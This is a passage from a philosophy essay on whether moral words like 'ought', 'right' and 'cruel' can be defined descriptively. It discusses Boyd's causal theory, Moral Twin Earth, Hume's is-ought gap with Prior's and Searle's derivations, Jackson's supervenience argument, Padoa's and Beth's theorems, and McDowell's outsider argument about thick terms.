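The argument therefore depends mainly on step 4. Tisthammer distinguishes a definition that captures the sense of a word from one that merely fits every possible case, as "H2O" does for "water". He says that the ordinary meaning of "ought" rules out a purely descriptive account of its *sense*. But step 4 is about facts, and he calls a fact descriptive if descriptive language can state what it is. Chemists can state what water is, although nobody could learn this by thinking about the sense of "water". Similarly, a naturalist can claim that a description states what an obligation is. The argument excludes this claim only if ordinary speakers are committed to a view about the property as well as the word, and a naturalist has no reason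 to grant that they are.

### Boyd's causal account and Railton's reforming definition

If "ought" names a natural property but cannot be defined, something other than a definition must connect the word to that property. Richard Boyd proposed in 1988 that the connection is causal. Very roughly, a word names a property if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that property. For example, people drank water, boiled it and watched it freeze, and they corrected their opinions as they went. As a result, what they said using the word "water" became more accurate about H2O, long before anyone knew water's chemical composition.

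Boyd thought that "good" might work similarly. He suggested that it names a cluster of things that satisfy human needs, including love, friendship, health, physical recreation, the enjoyment of art and control over one's own life. He called the cluster "homeostatic" because its members tend to support one another. Hambly and Yeo explain in *Against Metasemantics-First Moral Epistemology* that Boyd thought we could see the cluster's influence in how ideas about the good have changed as people learned more about human needs.

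Boyd himself considered an awkward case. In the sixteenth century, many people believed in the divine right of kings, and the well-being of kings and aristocrats, rather than of human beings in general, seems to have shaped how they talked about rights. Boyd replied that general human well-being was still the underlying influence. This may well be true, but it is a claim about history, which could have gone differently.

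Boyd's theory also seems to make moral questions too easy to answer. Suppose historians and psychologists found out which natural property regulates our use of "right" in the way Boyd requires. His theory would then imply that an act is right if and only if it has that property, without anyone having to consider whether the property matters. Hambly and Yeo argue that this reasoning can't justify a moral conclusion. They think people are strongly disposed not to accept that a property makes a moral difference until they have checked, usually by considering which acts seem right and whether those acts have the property. A theory of what moral words name has to respect this disposition, but the argument from Boyd's theory reaches its conclusion without this check.

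Hambly and Yeo add that the argument relies on the kind of judgment it is meant to replace. Suppose you see animals at the zoo that look like zebras. You conclude that they are zebras, and therefore that they aren't mules painted to look like them. But painted mules would look the same, so you needed some other reason to rule them out. Similarly, a main reason for accepting a theory of what "right" names is that it gives the correct results about particular acts, so we must already trust our moral judgments about those acts. This is a good objection to doing ethics by studying reference. It doesn't show that rightness is not a natural property, and they don't claim to have refuted Boyd's theory conclusively.

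Peter Railton, another American naturalist, gives what he calls a reforming definition. He doesn't claim that it captures what people already mean. In his account, what is good for a person is what he would want himself to want if he had full information and reasoned without mistakes. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. If he knew, he would want himself to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for him. For moral rightness, Railton considers what people would approve of under similar conditions if they counted everyone's interests equally.

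This is close to Lewis's definition of value and Firth's ideal observer. Railton expects his definition to change the meaning of the word somewhat, so it is no objection that one can sensibly doubt the definition. He asks us to judge it by whether we can use the reformed word for most of the same purposes as the old one, including recommending things to people in a way that they could care about. The drawback is that people can go on using the word in its old sense. If Railton tells Ann that repaying Bob is "right" in his sense, she can still ask whether she ought to do it, and if she means "ought" in the ordinary sense, his definition doesn't settle her question.

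### Moral Twin Earth

The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth, exactly like Earth except that its rivers and taps contain another compound, XYZ, instead of H2O. People there call XYZ "water". Most philosophers accept that "water" names XYZ on Twin Earth and H2O on Earth. If an astronaut from Earth said "This isn't water" and a local said "Yes, it is", they would have nothing left to argue about once a chemist explained the difference.

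In the early 1990s, Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons asked what would happen if the planets differed in their morality instead. On Moral Twin Earth, people use "right" and "wrong" as we do, to decide how to act and to praise and blame one another. But suppose that on Earth the property that causally regulates the use of "right" is producing the most happiness, while on Moral Twin Earth it is respecting what one owes to each person. (Horgan and Timmons suggest that people there are more prone to guilt than we are and less prone to sympathy.)

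Now suppose that Ann could give Bob's fifty pounds to a clinic, where it would do more good than it would do Bob. A visitor from Earth says "It is right for Ann to give the money to the clinic", and a visitor from Moral Twin Earth says "It is not right." On Boyd's theory:

- The visitor from Earth speaks truly, because giving the money to the clinic produces the most happiness.
- The visitor from Moral Twin Earth speaks truly, because giving the money to the clinic does not respect what Ann owes Bob.

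If Boyd's theory is true, the two remarks don't conflict, just as a remark about H2O doesn't conflict with one about XYZ. Yet the visitors seem to disagree about Ann, and they would keep arguing even after learning which property regulates each of their words. Horgan and Timmons conclude that the visitors mean the same thing by "right", and that Boyd's theory is therefore false.

They later used the same case against Jackson, whose method also gives the two words different meanings if the planets' common moralities mature differently. Eklund (2012), in *Alternative Normative Concepts*, considers the reply that there is only one mature common morality. That would follow if "mature" meant "correct about the moral facts", but the definition would then be trivial. If it means something like "free of inconsistencies", two communities can reach different mature moralities.

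Väyrynen (2018), in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, argues that Boyd's theory was never vulnerable to this case, because the theory puts an epistemic constraint on what a word can name. A word names a property only if what people believe when they use the word becomes more accurate about that property. It isn't enough for the property to influence how they use the word. This makes the case harder to set up, since one has to suppose that people on each planet are really learning about different properties. Hambly and Yeo think the constraint is too weak to include a check on whether the property matters morally, and it seems possible for two societies to each get better at tracking a different property.

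*Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* proposes a solution based on Peter Geach's reply to Moore. It compares "good" with words that need a noun to complete them, such as "small". A small elephant is small for an elephant, and nothing is just small. If "good" works the same way, it doesn't name a single property that different planets might confuse with another. But one would still need to describe the standard for being a good human being, as opposed to a good burglar, and the two planets could disagree about that as well.

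Other critics doubt the intuition. David Merli complains that Horgan and Timmons never explain how the words came to name different properties, and suspects that a fuller story would make their verdict less compelling. Janice Dowell argues that ordinary speakers have no special skill in judging whether a word in a hypothetical language means the same as one of theirs. Merli and David Copp suggest that the visitors may disagree about what to do without disagreeing about what is *morally* right.

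### A case with only one person

Sinhababu, in *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases*, avoids these replies by leaving out the second speaker. In the thought experiment, you are an astronaut who wakes up in hospital after a crash. An alien nurse tells you that you come from one of two very similar planets, C-Earth or D-Earth. On C-Earth, happiness regulates moral words, and everyone has become a consequentialist. On D-Earth, treating people as ends in themselves regulates moral words, and everyone is a deontologist. The nurse asks whether it would be wrong to push a man off a bridge to stop a trolley that is about to kill five people. You say it clearly would. She then learns that your spaceship came from C-Earth, so the crash must have scrambled your moral judgment.

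If Boyd's theory is correct, you should conclude from this news that pushing the man is right. Sinhababu thinks you would not, and he contrasts this with a scientific question. If you believed that water was H2O, and then learned that XYZ regulated the word "water" on your planet and that brain damage had scrambled your beliefs about chemistry, you would change your mind about water. Similarly, if you thought your friend Ben was short, and then learned that you had always used the name "Ben" for a tall man, you would accept that Ben is tall.

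The case doesn't require anyone to compare two languages, so Dowell's doubts don't apply. Merli and Copp's suggestion doesn't help much. The astronaut could say "It is morally right to push him, but I don't care about morality", but he would be giving up his moral opinion for a reason that seems irrelevant to it. For readers who are willing to push the man, Sinhababu replaces C-Earth with K-Earth, where the word "right" has come to apply to killing strangers.

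He also imagines the future of a planet like ours, where racism and sexism turn out to have been the strongest influences on moral language over the whole of history, and the concern for everyone's happiness in recent centuries was a brief exception. On the causal theory, racism and sexism would then be right. Boyd could reply that such influences don't make anyone's beliefs more accurate, but this assumes that the racists aren't becoming more accurate about the property that regulates *their* word.

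These cases are a serious problem for the view that causal regulation alone determines what "right" names, but they don't show that rightness isn't a natural property. Perhaps on every planet, including D-Earth, rightness is the property of producing the most happiness, and something other than causal regulation makes the word name it.

### Properties that attract words

That something might be the nature of the properties themselves. If Lewis was right that words tend to refer to properties that mark real similarities, one of the properties in the Moral Twin Earth story might be an especially eligible referent. Both planets' words might then refer to it, even though people on one of the planets usually apply their word to something else. The visitors would be talking about the same thing, and one of them would be mistaken about Ann.

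This gives the naturalist the result she wants, but it is hard to see why eligibility should matter to ethics. Eklund imagines two communities whose words for "tasty" apply to different foods. The foods that one community likes all contain a particular chemical, so its word picks out a more natural property. We wouldn't infer that its members have better taste. Similarly, if the deepest similarity between acts turned out to be how much energy they use, we wouldn't organise our lives around it. A defender can say that eligibility for a moral word depends on moral importance rather than physics, but importance is itself a normative concept.

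Williams (2018), in *Normative Reference Magnets*, explains the stability of "wrong" differently, and openly relies on moral assumptions. On his approach, the correct interpretation of people is the one that makes them most reasonable, given what they do and the evidence they have. Suppose it is reasonable to blame people only for what is really wrong. Then if a community has a word that leads its members to blame people for the acts they apply it to, the best interpretation of the word is "wrong", whichever acts those are. This deals neatly with Moral Twin Earth. A naturalist could accept it but would need another way to find out which natural property wrongness is. As a definition it would be circular, because it uses the ideas of reasonableness and wrongness to explain what "wrong" names.

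### What ordinary people say

The two visitors seem to disagree, and Horgan and Timmons infer from this that both visitors mean the same thing by "right". Psychologists and philosophers have tested whether ordinary people reason this way, but the closest experiments don't mention causal regulation.

In a 2011 study, Hagop Sarkissian and his colleagues told people about Dylan, who tries out a new knife by stabbing a random passer-by. An American student says the stabbing was wrong. A second speaker, who is either a fellow student, a member of a warrior culture in the Amazon, or an extraterrestrial with a very different psychology, says it was permissible. Participants rated how much they agreed that at least one speaker must be mistaken. They tended to agree when the second speaker was a fellow student, answered near the midpoint of the scale for the Amazonian, and tended to disagree for the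 extraterrestrial.

In *Moral disagreement and moral semantics*, Khoo and Knobe added a question about disagreement. They recruited 248 people online and gave each of them one of three similar stories, in which the speakers came from the same culture, different cultures or different planets. Each participant answered one of two questions, which made six groups of about forty people. Some said whether at least one speaker must be incorrect. Others judged whether the speakers disagreed, which the experimenters measured by asking about one speaker's rejection of the other's claim.

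The study weakens Horgan and Timmons's inference because people were more ready to see a disagreement than an error. If people can disagree when both could be correct, a naturalist can say that the two visitors disagree about Ann even though their words name different properties. But nobody told the participants that the words named different properties, and few can have had a theory of reference in mind. Khoo and Knobe say they assume only that people understand the English words, not that their answers are true.

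Answers to such questions may also depend on things other than meaning. Moss et al. (2025) report that people treat some moral questions as objective and others as relative, and suggest that they do so partly to signal how tolerant they are of disagreement. Someone who says that the extraterrestrial "could be correct" about stabbing people may therefore be signalling tolerance of aliens' views. In any case, the experiments do not address the astronaut's problem, since he is deciding what he himself thinks about the man on the bridge.

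### Choosing between two "oughts"

If we give up the intuition behind Moral Twin Earth and accept that the visitors' words name different properties from ours, Eklund argues, we are left with a worse problem. He considers the broadest "ought", which concerns what to do all things considered, and imagines a community whose word, "ought*", has the same role in deciding how to act but applies to different acts.

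In his example, one ought to respect people's rights, while one ought* to do whatever has the best results. The other community is about to sacrifice an innocent child for the greater good. We tell them that they ought not to, and they reply that they know this, but that they ought* to do it. We say that they should be guided by what they ought to do, and they answer that they should* be guided by what they ought* to do. Both sides' claims are true, and the community sacrifices the child.

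If we ask which word *ought* to guide people, the answer is trivially ours, and if they ask which one *ought\** to, the answer is trivially theirs. Eklund thinks that if there is a further question about which word should guide people, it can't be put into words, and it is uncomfortable to believe in such a question. If there is no further question, he says, we have no basis for regarding what we ought to do as objectively more important than what we ought\* to do, and moral questions matter less than we thought.

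*Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) makes a related point by imagining a visitor to Moral Twin Earth who knows all the normative facts and all the corresponding facts about the other community's norms. She still has to decide which set of facts to consult when she acts. A non-cognitivist would say we should expect this, because deciding what to do is not a matter of learning more facts.

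Eklund's problem also arises for non-naturalists. Two communities could use words that play the same role in deciding what to do but name different non-natural properties, and Parfit and Enoch would have to say why ours is the one that matters. One can avoid the problem by holding that this role determines what a word names, so that "ought*" couldn't apply to different acts from "ought". Ralph Wedgwood defends a view of this kind. Boyd's and Jackson's theories don't seem to allow this solution, because in both, what a word names depends partly on causes or on a community's opinions, and these can vary while the role stays the same.

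### Why reductions seem incredible

Many philosophers find reductions of normative properties incredible before looking at any argument, and Laskowski admits that he does too, although he is sympathetic to reduction. Mark Schroeder thinks this is because nobody has yet produced a reduction that looks as if it could be true. But Enoch suggests that we may want a theory of ethics to preserve the denial of any naturalist reduction, which implies that he would resist even reductions nobody has thought of. Laskowski infers that the incredulity comes before any assessment of particular reductions.

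His own explanation has two parts. Suppose that being wrong is failing to produce the most pleasure. When you think of an act as wrong, he suggests, you use a natural concept that picks out this property but that you can't analyse. He calls this concept "gnorw". Because you can't analyse it, reflection won't reveal that it has anything to do with pleasure. This would explain why proposed definitions seem false, but not why people also resist the claim that wrongness just turned out to be a certain natural property, as water turned out to be H2O.

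Laskowski therefore adds that thinking of an act as gnorw activates a desire to avoid such acts. To think of an act as wrong is to think of it as gnorw while having that desire. Thinking of the same act as failing to produce the most pleasure activates no desire. The two thoughts affect you so differently that they seem to be about different properties, even though they are about the same one.

This is a plausible account of how the impression could arise even if a reduction were true. But it requires everyone competent with "wrong" to share a desire, and some people seem to know what is wrong and not care. It also implies that such people should find reductions easier to believe than others do. This could be tested, but Laskowski notes that there are no experimental data yet on why people find reductions hard to believe. If his account is right, Enoch's impression of difference is poor evidence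 against naturalism, but a naturalist would still have to say which property Ann is thinking of when she thinks that it would be wrong to keep the money.

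## What logic and supervenience show about definability

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume complained that writers on morality begin with claims about God or human affairs and then suddenly start saying what people ought to do. He asked them to explain how they could deduce an "ought" from claims that seem entirely different from it. Philosophers now use "Hume's law" for the thesis that purely descriptive premises never entail a normative conclusion. This thesis may seem to imply that "ought" has no descriptive definition.

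### Hume's gap and the missing definition

It doesn't follow, because a definition would itself supply the missing link. Consider the argument "Bob is an unmarried man, so Bob is a bachelor." Its logical form doesn't make it valid, since "Bob is an unmarried man, so Bob is a plumber" has the same form. It becomes formally valid once we add the definition of "bachelor" as a premise. Now compare:

1. If Ann does not repay Bob, people who learn of it will resent her.
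2. Therefore, Ann ought to repay Bob.

This inference isn't formally valid either, but the crude rule about resentment would make it valid. That rule is wrong for other reasons, but a correct rule would make the inference valid in the same way. The philosopher Charles Pigden points out that we can't derive conclusions about hedgehogs from premises that don't mention hedgehogs, yet nobody concludes from this that "hedgehog" is indefinable.

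One could strengthen Hume's law to cover arguments that are valid because of what their words mean. The stronger law would rule out a descriptive definition of "ought", but, like the first step of Moore's argument, it would assume what anyone offering such a definition denies.

### Prior's "or"

In 1960 the New Zealand logician A. N. Prior showed that even the purely formal version of Hume's law is false, if every sentence is either descriptive or normative. One of his examples goes roughly like this:

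1. Tea-drinking is common in England.
2. Therefore, either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

This is valid, because "P or Q" follows from P whatever Q is. If the conclusion is normative, the argument is a counterexample to Hume's law. Suppose instead that the conclusion is descriptive. Then we can use it as a premise:

1. Tea-drinking is not common in England.
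2. Either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.
3. Therefore, all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

This is also valid, both premises are now descriptive, and the conclusion is plainly normative. So there is a counterexample either way.

Singer (2015), in *Mind the Is-Ought Gap*, rejects the natural reply that Hume was thinking only of simple conclusions, such as "Ann ought to repay Bob", because this restriction excludes both too much and too little. "Either Jane ought to eat tomato soup, or Ange ought to buy garlic bread" isn't simple, but Hume's law should still prevent us from deriving it from the facts. And suppose, in an example from Gideon Rosen, that "flurg" means to do something that one ought not to do in front of children. Then "Lauren is in front of children" entails "Lauren ought not to flurg", which is a simple conclusion.

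Singer's own repair uses Gibbard's pairs of worlds and plans. In the earlier example, the money is a loan in world L and a gift in world G, while plan R is to repay loans and plan K is to keep the money in either case. Singer counts a sentence as non-normative if it never distinguishes between plans within a world. Here is an argument like Prior's:

- The premise, "The money was a loan", has the content {(L, R), (L, K)}.
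- The conclusion, "The money was a loan or people ought to repay loans", has the content {(L, R), (L, K), (G, R)}.

The conclusion is normative, because in world G it allows plan R but not plan K. But someone who accepts the premise has already ruled out world G, and in world L the conclusion allows both plans, so it doesn't help her decide what to do. Singer's version of Hume's law is that no valid argument leads from non-normative premises to a conclusion that is normative *about the situations the premises describe*.

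This explains well why Prior's arguments are useless to anyone wondering what to do. But the proof is easy, because in any valid argument, adding the conclusion to the premises rules out nothing more.

Gillian Russell's *How to Prove Hume's Law* starts from a different counterexample, due to George Mavrodes. If "ought" implies "can", then "Ann cannot repay Bob" entails "It is not the case that Ann ought to repay Bob". In Russell's models, some possible worlds are "superb", and something ought to be so if it is so in every superb world. A sentence is normative if we can make it go from true to false just by changing which worlds are superb. Russell proves that non-normative premises don't entail a normative conclusion unless they guarantee it whichever worlds are superb. Mavrodes's argument falls under this exception, because if Ann repays Bob in no possible world, she repays him in no superb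 world, whichever worlds are superb.

Russell defends the exception by comparing "ought" with "I". In a story adapted from David Lewis, two gods know every fact one can state without words like "I" and "here". Neither can work out from these facts whether he is the god on the tallest mountain. But each can infer from "All gods live on mountains" that if he is a god, he lives on one, because this holds whoever he is.

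The comparison makes the exception look less arbitrary, but the exception covers every valid argument from non-normative premises. Changing which worlds are superb can't make true non-normative premises false, so any conclusion they entail stays true as well. The theorem explains how "is" can entail "ought", but it doesn't rule out any argument that would otherwise be valid.

Woods and Maguire, in *Model Theory, Hume’s Dictum, and the Priority of Ethical Theory*, criticise this whole approach and prefer to look for a metaphysical statement of the gap rather than offer a formal repair. They show that if we pair each world with an octopus instead of a set of norms, we can prove an exactly parallel theorem about octopuses. So Singer's theorem bears on ethics only if his division of sentences into normative and non-normative is right.

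They argue that Singer's test isn't neutral. Some philosophers think it is a conceptual truth that it is wrong to torture people just because they have inconvenienced you. If so, every admissible set of norms includes that claim, and the test classifies it as non-normative. The test also depends on the assumption that any set of norms can go with any set of facts, which a reductionist denies. If "Ann ought to repay Bob" just meant that people would resent her for not repaying him, there could be no world where they would resent her but the norms let her keep the money. The proofs can't be used against the reductionist, because their models are built on the assumption that reductionism is false.

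### Searle's promise

In 1964 the American philosopher John Searle tried to derive an "ought" from an "is" without any tricks with "or". Applied to Ann, his derivation goes:

1. Ann said to Bob, "I promise to pay you fifty pounds."
2. Ann promised to pay Bob fifty pounds.
3. Ann placed herself under an obligation to pay Bob fifty pounds.
4. Ann is under an obligation to pay Bob fifty pounds.
5. Ann ought to pay Bob fifty pounds.

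Searle added conditions, for example that Ann spoke in normal circumstances and wasn't acting in a play. The conclusion also holds only other things being equal, since she might have a more urgent obligation to somebody else.

Critics usually say that the step from 2 to 3 is the normative one. Imagine a village where a man who says "I pledge myself" to a landowner must, by custom, work for him unpaid for life. An anthropologist can report that a man has pledged himself and that the villagers treat him as bound, yet think he has no obligation to work. If "promised" in line 2 is used in this way to report a custom, line 3 follows only with the further premise that people *ought* to do what the custom of promising requires. Most of us accept this premise so readily that we hardly notice it.

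Searle replies that "promise" isn't a neutral word, because to promise just is to undertake an obligation. This makes the step from 2 to 3 valid, but it moves the difficulty to the step from 1 to 2, which now needs the principle that anyone who utters certain words in certain circumstances, as Ann did, acquires an obligation. This principle doesn't seem to be true by definition, though Searle could say that it is. Someone who thinks that promises never bind anyone seems to be mistaken about morality, if she is mistaken at all, rather than about English.

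Woods and Maguire use Searle's view to argue against Singer. If Searle is right, the fact that Ann said "I promise" restricts which norms can hold, so Singer has to count the report of what she said as normative. Searle's theory would then be consistent with Hume's law, which is hard to believe of a theory designed to derive "ought" from "is".

Even a successful derivation wouldn't define "ought". It would show that promising is sufficient for an obligation, but people also have obligations they never promised to meet, like pulling a drowning child out of a pond.

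### From supervenience to a shared extension

Frank Jackson argues in the other direction, that the descriptive facts already determine which acts are right. In *From Metaphysics to Ethics*, he reasons from supervenience to the conclusion that every moral word has the same extension as some descriptive phrase. As Suikkanen, in *Non-Naturalism*, sets out the argument for "right", it goes roughly as follows:

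1. Take every possible right act, and describe each one completely in descriptive words, including its relations to everything else in its world. Call the descriptions D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on.
2. Any act that fits one of these descriptions is right. Otherwise it would match a right act in every descriptive respect without being right, which supervenience excludes.
3. Join the descriptions into one long phrase, "is D₁ or D₂ or D₃ or ...".
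4. Every right act fits this phrase, because its own description is in it.
5. So "right" and the long phrase apply to exactly the same possible acts.

A miniature case shows how this works. Suppose that acts differ descriptively in only two ways, in whether they keep a promise (P) and whether they help someone (H). There are then four complete descriptions. If the right acts are those that keep a promise, whether or not they help anyone, the long phrase is

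(P ∧ H) ∨ (P ∧ ¬H)

which we can shorten to P. In the real case there are presumably infinitely many descriptions, and nobody knows whether the list can be shortened. (Some philosophers argue that the acts on it have no descriptive pattern in common.) Robert Brandom, in notes on Jackson's book, observes that Jackson doesn't even assume that there is a procedure for generating the list.

### Williamson's objection

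According to the supervenience principle that Jackson cites, if two possible worlds are exactly alike descriptively, they are exactly alike ethically. This principle compares whole worlds, but Step 2 compares individual acts. Williamson objects that only stronger supervenience principles would support Jackson's conclusion, and that these are more dubious.

We can see the difference by imagining a perfectly symmetrical universe with an Ann in each half who owes fifty pounds to a Bob. The two Anns are alike in every descriptive respect, including their surroundings. The principle about worlds still allows that one Ann ought to repay and the other needn't, provided that every world descriptively like this one also contains one Ann who ought to repay and one who needn't. But any description that fits one Ann's repayment fits the other's too, so no descriptive phrase, however long, applies only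 to the repayment that ought to be made.

Williamson is correct that the principle about worlds isn't enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* warns that there are many supervenience theses about ethics, and that they support different arguments. But it is very hard to believe that one Ann could have an obligation that her exact counterpart lacks. Most of the appeal of supervenience comes from comparing individuals, such as Ann and Carol, so Jackson could adopt the stronger principle. Suikkanen grants him that principle for the sake of argument and objects to something else.

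### Why an endless list is not a definition

Jackson adds the premise that two phrases pick out the same property if they apply to the same things in every possible case. It would follow that rightness is a descriptive property. Suikkanen reports that many non-naturalists reject this premise because of cases like being triangular and being trilateral, which they count as two properties and Jackson counts as one. But Stratton-Lake (2018) says in *Necessarily co-extensive predicates and reduction* that Jackson himself called the shared extension a "strong but not apodictic" reason to identify ethical and natural properties.

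Stratton-Lake argues that even if "right" and the long phrase name one property, we can't conclude that the property is descriptive. Learning that "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" name the same planet doesn't tell us what kind of planet it is. Chemists learned that water is H2O by finding out what samples of water had in common, and only then concluded that the two terms always apply to the same stuff. Jackson starts from the claim that "right" and the long phrase apply to the same acts, without having found anything that all right acts have in common.

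Whatever we conclude about the property, the list doesn't give the meaning of "right", because nobody could read all of it and people learn the word from a few examples. Jackson, quoted in *Naturalism and Normativity*, concedes that ethical language "may be needed in practice".

Another problem, besides length, is deciding which descriptions belong on the list. In the miniature case the list has just two entries, but someone still has to choose them from the four descriptions. A person who thinks that the right acts are those that help someone would write (P ∧ H) ∨ (¬P ∧ H) instead. Both people can accept every step of Jackson's argument and still disagree about which list is correct. The argument shows that there is *some* correct list if there are right acts and the stronger supervenience principle is true, but it doesn't provide a way to find that list without first making moral judgments.

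Jackson's conclusion is also compatible with Hume's law. On his view, no possible act fits Ann's complete description without being right, so the description guarantees that repaying Bob is right. Hume's law rules out only deriving this from the description by logic.

### Padoa's test

In 1900 the Italian logician Alessandro Padoa described a way to prove that a theory doesn't define one of its words in terms of the others. The method is to find two interpretations that both make the theory true and have the same objects and the same reading of every other word, but differ in what the word in question applies to.

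The test works because a definition would make such a pair impossible. Suppose the theory implied that an act is obligatory if and only if it fits a certain description that doesn't contain "obligatory". Two interpretations that agreed on all the other words would agree on which acts fit the description, and therefore on which acts are obligatory.

Suppose Ann has promised to meet Bob at noon, and on the way she finds an injured cyclist. She can keep her promise (act *k*) or help the cyclist (act *h*), but not both. The theory contains these facts and a single moral axiom, that exactly one of the two acts is obligatory. With O for "is obligatory", the axiom is

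(Ok ∧ ¬Oh) ∨ (Oh ∧ ¬Ok)

Two interpretations make the theory true:

| | Keeps a promise | Gives help | Obligatory (first interpretation) | Obligatory (second interpretation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* | yes | no | yes | no |
| *h* | no | yes | no | yes |

The interpretations agree on every descriptive matter and differ on "obligatory", so the theory doesn't define that word. More descriptive facts won't help. We could add that Bob will be furious, that the cyclist is in pain and that everyone in town expects Ann to stop. But a sentence that doesn't contain "obligatory" is either true in both interpretations or false in both, so it can't exclude just one of them. This is Hume's gap in miniature. (The permutation problem is similar, but it involves swapping two moral words rather than moving one word from one act to another.)

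Now add the principle "keep promises". With K for "keeps a promise", it says

∀x (Kx → Ox)

or, in words, every act that keeps a promise is obligatory. It follows that *k* is obligatory, and by the axiom *h* isn't. The second interpretation no longer makes the theory true, and the enlarged theory implies a definition:

∀x (Ox ↔ Kx)

But the new principle is a moral claim. A descriptive version, such as "people generally keep promises", would still have allowed both interpretations. If we had added "give help" instead, the theory would have defined "obligatory" as "gives help".

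A reductionist can reply that the test shows only what this theory leaves out. A theory whose only claim is that exactly one of two men is a bachelor also fails to define "bachelor", though the word has a good definition. She would add her own definition of "obligatory" to the theory and say that it reports the word's meaning and makes no moral claim. The test can't refute her, because its result depends on which theory is tested. But someone who thinks that Ann should help the cyclist, and denies that she is obliged to keep her promise, still seems to understand "obligatory". That is good reason to count "keep promises" as a moral opinion. The reductionist needs a principle that people can't reject so easily while still understanding the word.

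### Beth's theorem

The Dutch logician Evert Beth proved in 1953 that Padoa's test never misses a definition. Suppose that for a theory T there is no pair of interpretations of the kind Padoa described, so that any two interpretations which make T true and agree on all the other words also agree on "obligatory". Then T implies an explicit definition,

∀x (Ox ↔ φ(x))

where φ is a formula of finite length that doesn't contain O. The theorem applies to theories in first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "or", "not", "all" and "some".

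Even if the descriptive facts determine which acts are obligatory, Beth's theorem doesn't give Jackson a finite definition to replace his endless list, because supervenience doesn't satisfy the theorem's condition. Suppose we add to the theory about Ann that acts that are alike descriptively are alike in whether they are obligatory. Both interpretations still make the theory true, because *k* and *h* aren't alike descriptively. Someone who believes in supervenience may be right that only one interpretation could be correct, given the facts, but Beth's theorem requires the theory itself to exclude the other.

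A learner who knows every descriptive fact about Ann, Bob and the cyclist still can't tell which act is obligatory if she has only the first theory. If she also has "keep promises", Beth's theorem guarantees a definition of "obligatory", which is easy to find here. With a more complicated theory whose axioms she could list, she could in principle check proofs one by one until she found a definition. She could then replace "obligatory" with descriptive words and sort the acts, provided she could tell which ones fitted the description.

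She would still have received moral principles from somebody else, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that they are true. A second learner who received "give help" would have an equally good definition by Beth's standard, and would sort the two acts the other way round. A definition also doesn't make either learner use the word to guide action. The first learner could correctly apply her definition to *k*, and then stop for the cyclist without thinking she had done anything she ought not to do.

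## Whether someone with only descriptions could learn to apply a moral word

The learner who had to choose between keeping a promise and helping a cyclist needed somebody to give her a moral principle. But people mostly learn words like "cruel" and "kind" from examples, and perhaps someone with only descriptive words could learn them that way too. In "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981), the philosopher John McDowell argued that she might have no way to tell whether the next act was cruel, however many cruel acts she had seen and however well she could describe them.

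Philosophers use "thick terms" for words that both describe and evaluate, such as "cruel" and "kind". "Ought" and "wrong" are thin terms, which give little or no idea of what an act is like. McDowell meant his argument to cover both kinds of term.

### McDowell's outsider

McDowell was arguing against non-cognitivists like Hare, who divide the meaning of a thick term into a description and an attitude. On their view, the description settles which things the term applies to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* explains the argument with the word "chaste". Suppose an outsider doesn't understand a community's sexual morality. If a description settles what counts as chaste, she should be able to work it out by watching how people use the word, and then apply it to new cases without knowing what they see in chastity. McDowell's supporters think it is clear that she couldn't.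 His reasoning, applied to "cruel", goes roughly like this:

1. Cruelty supervenes on the descriptive facts.
2. This leaves open the possibility that cruel acts share no descriptive pattern that sets them apart from other acts.
3. If they share no such pattern, an outsider could have a very long list of cruel acts, all described without moral words, and still be unable to tell whether a new act belongs on it.
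4. To see why the acts on the list belong together, she might have to understand the word "cruel".

Simon Blackburn named the idea that the things a moral word applies to have no descriptive pattern in common "shapelessness". Supervenience neither rules this out nor supports it. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, points out that McDowell claimed only to be removing a "prejudice" against the idea.

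Väyrynen also distinguishes the claim that the meaning of "cruel" doesn't include a descriptive pattern from the stronger claim that cruel acts have no such pattern, even one that people could discover only by thinking hard about cruelty. An outsider would have trouble applying the word only if the stronger claim is true. If all and only good things were pleasant, for instance, an outsider could find the good things by looking for pleasant ones, even if "good" doesn't mean "pleasant".

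### A rule that fits the list and fails on the next case

Suppose Ellen has no moral words, and goes to live in a village where people use "cruel" as English speakers do. In her first week they apply it to kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person, and leaving someone out of a party. They don't apply it to a doctor who causes pain by performing a spinal tap. (The philosopher Margaret Little uses similar examples.) Ellen writes down a rule that fits all four cases:

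An act is cruel if and only if it causes pain or distress and is not medical treatment.

The next case is adapted from Kirchin's *Thick Evaluation* (2017). A little girl desperately wants some chocolate, and her father refuses to share his because he is worried about her teeth. Ellen's rule implies that this is cruel, but the villagers say he is being kind. Ellen changes the second half of the rule to "and the person doing it is not trying to benefit the one who suffers". Then an examiner fails an incompetent medical student to protect the student's future patients. The student is distraught, but nobody calls the examiner cruel. So Ellen changes the rule again, to "and the person doing it is not trying to benefit anyone". The next day a boy kicks a dog to amuse his friends. Since he is trying to benefit his friends, the rule implies that he isn't cruel.

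Ellen could add that amusement doesn't count as a benefit. But at a wedding, the best man embarrasses the groom to amuse the guests, and the villagers think this is affectionate. The villagers seem to be asking whether the benefit justifies the distress, and Ellen doesn't have the word "justifies".

The failure of a few simple rules doesn't show that every rule would fail. Hare thought that an outsider could notice similarities between old cases and new ones, and so apply the word to the new ones. He pointed out that we can use a thick term in a purely descriptive way by putting it in scare quotes, as when an atheist says that a film is "blasphemous". This shows that someone who understands the word can set aside the attitude it expresses, but not that Ellen, who has never understood the word, could learn the description by itself. McDowell would say that the similarities between the cases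 are evaluative, so she wouldn't notice them.

A non-cognitivist can also accept that Ellen would fail. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka suggest that calling a distribution of goods "just" means roughly that it is good and that it has some properties, as a distribution, that make any distribution with them good. This analysis doesn't specify the properties, so to find out which distributions are just, one has to decide which properties make a distribution good. An outsider who makes no evaluations can't do that. Blackburn similarly says that people who draw the wrong moral conclusions from the facts "moralize badly, but need not be confused". McDowell's argument is therefore a problem only for those non-cognitivists who think that a description determines what the word applies to. A reductionist can't avoid the problem this way, because she needs a description that applies to the right acts.

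### The case for a pattern

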